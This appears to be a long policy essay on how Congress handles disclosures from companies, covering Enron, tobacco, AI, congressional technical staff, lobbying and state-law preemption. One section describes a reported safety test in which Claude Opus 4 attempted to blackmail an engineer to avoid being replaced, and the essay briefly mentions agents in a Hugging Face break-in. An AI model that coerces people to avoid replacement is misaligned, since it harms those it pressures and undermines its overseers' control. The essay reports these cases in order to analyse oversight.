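Enron had hidden its debts in partnerships that did not appear in its main accounts. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and many lost retirement savings held in company shares. Sherron Watkins, a vice president, had warned the chief executive about the accounting in a letter in August 2001. House investigators found the letter and made it public in January 2002.

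The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill in April. On 18 June the Senate Banking Committee approved a stricter one, 17–4. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted misstating $3.8 billion of expenses. The full Senate passed the stricter bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act two weeks later. The law created a board to oversee auditors, made executives certify their companies' accounts, and protected employees of listed companies who report fraud.

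The tobacco case began with much better evidence from insiders. In April 1994, the heads of seven companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In May, newspapers began publishing internal papers from one of those companies, Brown & Williamson. In the papers, its general counsel had called nicotine addictive in 1963. Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, was investigating the industry.

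Republicans won the House in November 1994. Thomas Bliley, who represented the Richmond, Virginia, area, where Philip Morris was a major employer, became chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Henry Waxman's tobacco inquiry ended. In 1998, a Senate vote to end debate on a tobacco bill fell three short of the 60 needed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate cigarettes without new authority from Congress. The House voted to grant that authority in 2008, but President Bush threatened a veto and the Senate did not act. The law passed in 2009, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency and Philip Morris supported it.

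Change came sooner outside Congress. Mississippi's attorney general sued the industry in May 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states copied him. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* credits most of the action on tobacco to the Mississippi attorney general's legal theories. The fifteen-year figure is therefore right for federal regulation but overstates how long the industry went without consequences.

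Each theory explains part of the difference. Downs would expect interest to last longer in a problem that more people share, and about half of American households owned shares in 2001, while roughly a quarter of adults smoked. Kingdon's theory fits because regulators had proposed limits on auditors in 2000, so Congress had ideas ready when Enron failed. Baumgartner and Jones best explain why the tobacco fight moved to the states.

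Birkland's theory best explains why the Enron law passed so quickly. WorldCom's admission is the most useful evidence because it came between two votes on largely the same bill. Four committee members opposed the bill in June, but no senator did in July. The approaching midterm election may have helped, but senators already knew its date in June. Watkins's letter probably mattered much less than the collapse, because Enron was already bankrupt when the public read it.

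The tobacco delay lasted as long as it did mostly because of who could block action. A new chair ended the inquiry, a minority of senators stopped the 1998 bill, and a veto threat stopped the 2008 bill. Public interest surely rose and fell over those years, but majorities in the Senate in 1998 and the House in 2008 were prepared to act. The comparison covers only two cases, which differ in many ways, so it cannot rule out other causes, including the tobacco industry's lobbying.

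Social media and AI disclosures have so far looked more like those about tobacco than those about Enron. They provide strong evidence of what companies knew, but they have not been accompanied by a sudden loss that most voters feel.

### The 2026 midterms

AI had become a campaign issue by the autumn of 2026. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centers in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI.

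Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterms, as at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this was not "the AI election", because AI seems to have decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The day after the election, Democrats were discussing how to keep their promises of lower prices, affordable health care and an end to a conflict in the Middle East (News From The States, 2026, *Following midterm landslide, Democrats pressed by supporters to deliver on promises*). In Downs's account, issues like these could displace AI.

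The 2026 election's most certain effect is on negative agenda control, the power to block bills from a vote. From January, Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor, and Democrats with subpoena power will chair the committees, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. Senator Edward Markey joked that they would issue a great many subpoenas. The election gave the committee chairs to the party whose members had been writing the letters, whereas the 1994 election took the chairmanship from the legislator who was investigating an industry.

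Passing a law is harder. Hashim estimated the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. In January, the main obstacle will therefore probably change from leaders who would not schedule votes to too few votes to overcome a filibuster or veto, the obstacle Krehbiel describes.

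Hashim still expects a strong bill on frontier AI to pass in the first months of 2027. He thinks Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after such a heavy election defeat, that companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump might sign. In Kingdon's model, the election made the politics stream more favorable to a bill while the problem was still getting attention.

Others are more doubtful. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, compared the moment with the social media debate after 2016. According to Newsroom America's summary, he argued that Congress never produced meaningful regulation then, and that judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. Massie, who is leaving Congress, said on X, "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it."

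A markup of a single agreed bill by the spring would be early evidence for Hashim's forecast. If the new chairs mostly hold hearings while several bills compete, Newton's comparison will look better.

### When waiting is reasonable

Delay is sometimes reasonable. A disclosure can be misleading, experts can disagree about what it means, and a rushed law can impose large burdens for little benefit. A bad law is also hard to repeal once agencies and companies have adapted to it.

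The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the standard example of a law passed quickly, had drawbacks but was not a disaster. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Roberta Romano (2005) argued that Congress had adopted several of its rules although existing research gave little reason to expect them to work. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) were less critical in *SOX after Ten Years*, which reviewed more than 120 studies. They found that the law's direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, but declined over time. Financial reporting seemed to improve, though the research did not firmly establish that the law was the cause.

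A legislature that is waiting for better evidence should use the time to get it, and we can check whether it does. Congress fails this test on tobacco. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964 and called nicotine addictive in 1988. The delay after 1994 settled no basic scientific question, although it left time to argue about the remedy.

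The revisions before the 2024 Senate vote probably improved the Kids Online Safety Act, but nobody has identified a similar benefit from its later wait in the Commerce Committee.

The case for waiting on AI depends on what Congress is asked to do. Experts disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, so it is reasonable to hesitate before banning a technology many people use. That uncertainty is also a reason for inquiries and audits, because they produce the missing evidence.

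Waiting also does more harm when the technology changes quickly. Newton argues that AI is developing much faster than social media did, so if legislators wait for complete evidence about today's models, companies might have replaced those models by the time a law passes.

Congress could reduce the risk of acting early by giving a law an expiry date. E. Scott Adler and John Wilkerson showed in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2012) that much of what Congress does is renew laws that are about to lapse. An expiry date would let members correct early mistakes and bring the subject back to the agenda even if the public had lost interest, but it would also let opponents end the law by letting it lapse.

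## Do legislators have the technical staff to use what they are told?

Waiting for better evidence helps Congress only if someone who works there can interpret it. Few members can do so themselves. "Most of us are Gilligan," said Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, comparing his colleagues to the hapless sailor in a 1960s television comedy. "There aren't a whole lot of professors." R Street (2018), a study of technical advice to Congress, quoted him and noted that members have to rely on their staff and the legislature's support agencies.

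### Reading an internal safety test

An AI company's safety test illustrates what those advisers have to do. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. The testers had placed the model in an invented company and let it read emails saying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They had also left it few other ways to avoid replacement. In one version of the test, the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs.

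Anthropic itself published the result, so this was not a disclosure. Suppose an employee had instead shown a committee a single slide with that figure.

A committee aide would first have to work out what the 84 percent figure means. It is the share of runs in which the model resorted to blackmail in one scenario that testers built to pressure it, so it does not measure how often the model threatens real users. An employee who said "our model blackmails people 84 percent of the time" would be exaggerating. A company could rightly call the scenario contrived, but it would still have to explain why its training had not prevented the behavior.

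The aide would then have to ask for the right records. A useful request would cover:

- the full text of the scenario, and of any versions the testers tried and dropped
- the number of runs and the results for each version of the model, including the one the company released
- transcripts of the runs, with the model's written reasoning
- messages in which managers discussed the result before the release

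At a hearing, the aide has to notice when an answer is true but beside the point, and hand the member a follow-up question.

| Possible answer | What it leaves open | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| "We have not seen this in normal use" | Whether the company would notice it | How many conversations did you check, and how? |
| "That was an early version" | Whether the later version is any better | What did the released version score on the same test? |
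| "We followed our safety policy" | Whether the policy could have stopped the release | What result would have delayed it? |

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, about the blackmail test at a House hearing in June 2025. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the exchange. Dunn wanted to know whether an AI might use his bank information against him. Clark said no and pointed out that the company publishes such research, but publishing it does not explain why the risk is low. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better, but he did not ask how the released model had scored.

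The hardest task is writing a definition without loopholes. If a bill made companies report every test in which a model threatens someone, they could legally report less by running fewer difficult tests. If it covered only behavior in normal use, it wouldn't cover the invented company. If it applied only to models above a certain size, it would miss a smaller model with the same abilities. A better draft might require companies to run particular tests and report the results, whatever they are, but someone would then have to keep the tests up to date.

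This work requires an aide who has read enough such tests to know where the weak points usually are and who has a few days to spend on one, but little of it requires a doctorate.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own agency for technical advice. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, mainly because members felt they depended too much on the executive branch. In the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the agency's later history.

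The Office of Technology Assessment's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143 employees, and the office also relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. In *The OTA Legacy*, the office described its work as deeper and more technical than that of the other congressional agencies.

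Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. A study could begin in three ways:

- A committee chair could request it, alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members.
- The governing board could order it.
- The director could start it after consulting the board.

A member who was not a chair could not directly commission work from the office. The office convened panels of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, and its reports set out options without recommending one. Its board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, a power that would be useful after a disclosure.

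The most common complaint was that the office was slow. A report could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. The office also offered quicker help through briefings, memoranda and testimony. In its early years, some critics had complained that it wrote too many short analyses.

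Others called the Office of Technology Assessment biased. In 1984 it published a paper casting doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and it refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan, but in the same paper it praised the office's quality controls.

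Republicans won Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink its staff, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort to end its funding, admitted it had done a good job but said other agencies could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office, one of the agencies Packard had in mind, employed auditors and accountants, not scientists.

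People who want the office back disagree about why it closed. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames conservative hostility to independent expertise. Erica Goldman, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part*, argues that both parties had come to trust the office by the late 1980s and that it closed because too few members of Congress ever used it.

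Goldman's explanation fits the earlier history better. In 1979, when Democrats controlled both chambers, the Democratic senator Jim Sasser was already passing on colleagues' complaints about duplicated and unread studies. The office's design also contributed to the low demand, since most members could not ask it for a study and so had little reason to defend it. But the office survived those complaints for years and closed only when a new majority was looking for cuts.

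### Who advises Congress now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, has taken over much of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment. It set up a science and technology team of 49 people in 2019, which had grown to 129 by July 2022 (GAO 2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, including 41 with doctorates. That is more than the 143 employees the law allowed the Office of Technology Assessment, so Congress does have technical advisers. Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, made a similar point in reply to a critic, listing the consulting and training his team had provided to Congress.

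The team's subjects are less well suited to disclosures from AI companies. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, including some still in progress. Eight are about AI, and about half of those cover its uses in fields such as medicine and weather hazards. One covers how companies develop and train generative models, but none is devoted to safety testing. A committee with a leaked test result would more likely ask the team for a consultation than an assessment. In 2024, the team gave more than 90 consultations, on all subjects, to a Congress of 535 voting members.

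GAO as a whole is shrinking. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 would pay for 3,210 full-time positions, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reported that Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that staff losses might mean longer waits before new work begins. The science team may also have shrunk since the 2025 projection.

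In October, GAO made AI a priority in its five-year plan and promised to hire specialists faster (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Whether it can afford them depends on Congress. A House committee has voted to cut GAO's budget by 25 percent, while a Senate draft would raise it by nearly 6 percent (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December.

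The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions much faster. In fiscal year 2019, it had 543 employees to cover every subject from taxes to defense, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It had asked for four more technology policy staff for 2017, but the House spending bill funded none of them, according to a dissent by two Democratic appropriators that the Federation of American Scientists quoted.

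AI may help a small staff do more. In June 2026 the House Administration Committee held a hearing titled *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis*. An analyst with a good model could search thousands of leaked pages in an afternoon, but a committee would have to be careful about putting a whistleblower's documents into a system run by the company the documents are about.

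Committee aides draft most of the questions and bills, but there seems to be no official count of how many have technical training. The number of committee aides fell sharply in 1995 because the new Republican majority had promised to cut House committee staff by a third.

Outside groups supply some of the missing expertise by paying for fellows, specialists who work in a congressional office for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists since 2016. Fellows cost Congress almost nothing, but they leave quickly. One who arrived in time for Frances Haugen's testimony in October 2021 would normally have left well before the Senate voted on the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024.

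Members may also wonder whose views a fellow represents. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding fellows in offices that worked on AI policy. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about conflicts of interest among Anthropic staff who had worked for that foundation or in the Biden administration.

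### Have the questions improved?

Most people remember Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before 44 senators on 10 April 2018 as the low point. It came after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. When Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Utah Republican, asked how Facebook could sustain a business whose users paid nothing, Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads."

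That exchange makes the hearings look worse than they were. Hatch may have known the answer, since he went on to talk about what users give in return for free services. The next day Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, pressed Zuckerberg until he acknowledged that Facebook collected some data on people who had never joined. Senator Richard Blumenthal became a joke in 2021 for asking a Facebook executive to commit to "ending finsta", as if it were a product, but earlier in the same hearing he had correctly explained that finstas are teenagers' secret second accounts.

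The AI hearings of 2025 were uneven too. At the June hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, used a film clip to warn of a "rogue AI army". Other members asked about AI systems that conduct their own research and about hidden behavior that a developer might miss. Mowshowitz, who is usually scathing about such hearings, thought some of the questions were excellent. But Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence with too little time left for a reply, and a witness answering Seth Moulton of Massachusetts ran out of time just as he reached the same subject. Better staff can do little about the time limit, which is usually five minutes per member.

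Six of the ten members of a House subcommittee attended a September 2025 hearing on AI's future. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), one of the three witnesses, the president of a trade association, explained what AI could do and then asked for a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws.

The best questions of 2026 came in writing. Representative Greg Casar's second letter to OpenAI identified the gaps in the company's first reply. Dunn's question had no such follow-up. The letter suggests that the most interested offices have become better at asking questions, but it is weak evidence about Congress in general. A proper comparison would score every question in a large set of transcripts, including the unremarkable ones.

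### Technology offices in Europe

European parliaments began setting up technology offices in the 1980s, partly on the American model, and kept them after Congress closed its own.

| Parliament | Office and starting year | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| France | OPECST, 1983 | Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators, who write the reports themselves with advice from a scientific council |
| European Union | STOA, 1987 | Mostly outside researchers, on topics chosen by a panel of members |
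| United Kingdom | POST, 1989 | A small staff and visiting doctoral students, who write short briefings for all members |
| Germany | TAB, 1990 | Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under contract to the Bundestag |

In the French office, members examine the evidence themselves, so at least a few of them know it well, though a report by politicians may look less independent. The German office is closer to the American one, with long studies commissioned through the parliament's research committee. The British briefings are usually about four pages long and available to everyone in Parliament, which avoids two of the old American office's main weaknesses. But a member can't tell from a general briefing on AI whether a particular leaked document is misleading, and none of the four offices has the job of examining leaks.

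It is hard to show how much influence these offices have. *Bridges between Science, Society and Policy* (Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas, 2004) distinguishes an assessment's possible effects on what people know, on their opinions and on what they do. The first is the easiest to demonstrate, because researchers can ask members whether they read and valued a report. Showing that a report changed a law means guessing how members would have voted without it.

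### Ignorance or disagreement?

Disclosures that anyone can understand have so far not led to laws more often than technical ones. They should have if legislators failed to act mainly because they didn't understand what they were told. Meta's chatbot rules were easy to understand without an expert, but the GUARD Act has got no further than the first Kids Online Safety Act did. This compares only two bills, and their remedies differ, but a large effect of poor understanding would probably show up even here.

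The old technology office's history supports this. Congress had the office's advice for two decades but was deadlocked over oil spill liability for much of that time. A detailed technical paper on missile defense did not produce agreement either, and four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted."

Members of Congress now know a fair amount about AI. The Senate held private forums on it in 2023, and a House task force studied it in 2024. When senators heard METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in this September, they disagreed less about what the agents had done than about whether China would pause and who should be liable, questions a computer scientist could not have settled.

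Technical ignorance probably does most of its harm earlier in the process, where it leaves little trace. An aide who doesn't understand a test result may never write the letter that would start an inquiry. Some political disagreements, including those over the Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care and age checks, also involve a technical question. Good advice could narrow those disputes and would make it harder for opponents to use uncertainty as an excuse.

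A shortage of technical staff seems to explain vague requests and missed follow-ups better than it explains why bills stall after a committee approves them. The shortage is also partly Congress's own choice, and members did not need technical expertise to understand that choice. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million to reopen the technology office, but the final law left the money out.

### Proposals to revive the office

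The latest attempt is H.R. 10946, which five representatives introduced on 29 October 2026. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads it. His cosponsors include Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Takano says that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future", and Foster says that it has been poorly prepared for technical issues for years.

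*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks. That would be fast enough for legislators to use the answers after a leak. Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules 33 days before the Senate hearing on them, so a committee that asked about them right away could have had an answer more than two weeks before the hearing.

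An 18-month study would be much less useful for AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the House Oversight Committee in September 2025 that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks 6 to 23 times as long by the time the study came out as when it began.

The bill is weaker on staffing. The office could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year. This would keep its knowledge current but leave it with little institutional memory. It could also create conflicts of interest, since an engineer on leave from an AI company should not examine a leak from that company or its rivals. The bill also specifies no funding. The last request was for $6 million, which would pay for about 30 people at the old office's cost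 per person.

Congress could instead restart the old office, because the law that created it was never repealed. That would take only money and new appointments to the board and its advisory council. Restarting the office would bring back the board's subpoena power, but also the rule that gave most members of Congress no way to ask for a study.

A third choice is to expand existing agencies, as the National Academy of Public Administration recommended in a study that Congress ordered in 2018. This avoids duplication, the complaint that helped close the first office. But GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and Heller reports that those disputes have made GAO's funding contentious. Its technical advisers could therefore lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology.

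The new bill's two-week rule is its best feature, and it addresses Goldman's point about demand as long as any member can use it. To handle disclosures, the office would also need permanent core staff, conflict-of-interest rules and a secure way to read confidential documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* makes the simplest case for funding all this, which is that Congress should not have to learn about a technology only from the people selling it. If H.R. 10946 lapses in January, Takano's party will control the committees that receive the next version.

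## How does lobbying shape what follows a disclosure?

A large technology company accused in a disclosure usually has staff in Washington who can call congressional offices the same day. They can question the witness's credibility, lend expertise to offices that have little, promote a different bill, or accept new rules in exchange for something the company wants. Industry-funded political committees can also threaten to spend against a legislator at the next election. Companies have tried all of these tactics since 2021, with much more success at preventing federal laws than at getting the ones they want.

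### Facebook's answer to Haugen

While Frances Haugen was testifying in October 2021, a Facebook spokesman pointed out on Twitter that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram. After the hearing, the company added that she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

Haugen herself had told senators that she did not work on child safety. The company's points would have mattered more if she had been describing her own experience, but her main evidence was other employees' research, and its value did not depend on her rank.

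In private, the company's message was more political. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Facebook's Pushback* (2021) that Facebook's Washington staff told Republicans that Haugen was trying to help Democrats, and told Democratic aides that Republicans were focused on the company's ban on posts supporting Kyle Rittenhouse, a teenager who had shot two men dead at a protest. Either message could make members distrust colleagues in the other party, whose votes they would need to pass a bill in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, still went on to sponsor the Kids Online Safety Act together.

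### Expertise and alternative bills

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and political advice that a busy office cannot produce itself. On this account, a company can influence legislation without changing anyone's mind, by helping its allies get more done than its critics' allies.

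Google's reported help in writing state chatbot laws fits this description. So does a Senate hearing on AI competition in May 2025, where all four witnesses were executives of AI, computing or chip companies. One of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, had urged senators to regulate AI two years earlier. He now called proposals for government approval before release "disastrous", according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which attributes part of the change to the new administration's friendlier policies. Altman told the senators that experience had made him more worried about rules going too far. An aide with no independent expert to call would struggle to weigh the two explanations.

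On children's safety, Meta has promoted a different kind of bill, which would make app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, check users' ages and get parents' consent for downloads. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a group that campaigns for such bills. A single check at the store could be simpler and more private than a separate check in every app. But it would not make Meta change how Instagram ranks posts, which was Haugen's main complaint, and Meta's competitors would have to do most of the work.

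Technology companies were divided over the Kids Online Safety Act. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the heads of Snap and X supported the bill, which Microsoft had also endorsed. Meta did not endorse it when senators asked. Mark Zuckerberg said its basic spirit was right but that he would debate how to carry it out.

Much of the public opposition came from trade associations. NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the bill was unconstitutional. It has also sued several states over their own laws on children's online safety, and in September 2023 it persuaded a federal judge to block California's law. Through an association, a company can oppose a popular bill without doing so under its own name. Opponents in Congress can also cite a court ruling against a state law as a reason to consider a similar federal bill legally doubtful.

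### What the companies spend

Meta reported spending about $20 million on federal lobbying in 2021 and more than $24 million in 2024, the year the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act. Companies must list the bills they lobby on but not what they spend on each, so the filings do not show how much of this money went to lobbying on issues related to children. Meta also lobbies on AI, privacy and competition law.

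Big Tech's lobbying spending remains high. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech company. The AI developers spend less, but their budgets are growing faster. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Google's spending barely changed, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic also spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter.

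The most recent figures for the three AI companies come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. It gives only their combined lobbying spending, which was 61 percent higher than a year earlier.

| Company | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |
| Google | About $6.5 million | January to June |
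| Anthropic | $3.53 million | January to June |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | January to June |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | About $7.5 million | July to September |

The counts are hard to reconcile. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million together and that Nvidia spent less than Anthropic. One count may include fees to outside lobbying firms that the other leaves out. On either count, Meta spent about as much in three months as OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for six months.

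These totals leave out separate spending by trade associations, lobbying in the states, and most advertising. Eleven technology companies and their associations spent a combined $20 million in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

### The preemption dispute

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies that operate nationwide often want it, so a bill's sponsor can offer it if the industry accepts a federal rule in return.

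The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, makes the usual case for preempting state AI laws. It argues that conflicting rules could discourage companies from offering products nationwide, after legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states, in the first four months of 2025. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Insiders have a stake because California already requires some of what witnesses asked Congress for in 2024, including published safety plans and whistleblower protections.

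In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years and contained no federal rules to replace them. Senators changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to one version or the other.

Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the main Senate supporter of the ban, negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision, 99–1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose.

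Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has opposed each of these federal moves. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant can still influence a legislature. That threat did not stop the states in general, which were increasingly regulating AI six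 months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

#### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that made the trade explicit. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, proposed audits of the developers of the most advanced models and a ban on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In return, the federal government would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the rest of the exchange:

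- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.
- Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.
- The bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, in the words of Trahan's office. The draft itself makes no distinction between this and preemption.

Employees in most states would have gained a protection that Helen Toner and William Saunders had requested at the 2024 Senate hearing. In California, a federal rule would probably have replaced an existing state rule. The draft's audit standard was also fairly loose. Auditors would have assessed whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company optimistic about the benefits could have justified a good deal of risk.

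Carson said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed preemption.

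Trahan's own party gave her little support, and many Democrats thought the draft conceded too much. A House Democratic commission on AI said on the day the draft was released that it could not be the basis for productive talks, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, supported preemption but wanted AI legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee instead of from Obernolte.

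#### From ceiling to floor

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The main requirements listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) do not include whistleblower protection, so the new bill may omit that part of the June exchange.

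Meanwhile, the administration kept looking for ways to act without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal law already overrides some state AI rules, such as Colorado's. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI law in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. The new law is milder and based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." No court had ruled on the lawsuits when the state weakened its law, though the legislature may also have had its own doubts about the original.

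After the midterms, the bargaining moved in the other direction. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This would deny the industry most of what it wanted, because a nationwide company would still have to meet the strictest state's standard. It would also create a new argument over who decides whether a law is more protective, since a state might require fewer audits than the federal law but impose larger fines.

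As of late November 2026, no statute had overridden the state AI laws and no court had accepted the administration's theory. The new Democratic House will take up preemption in January, but Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that Trump can still veto legislation. Democrats who want him to sign a safety bill may therefore have to offer more preemption than Trahan's floor provides.

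### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The AI industry copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against candidates who favored regulation and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's goal as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

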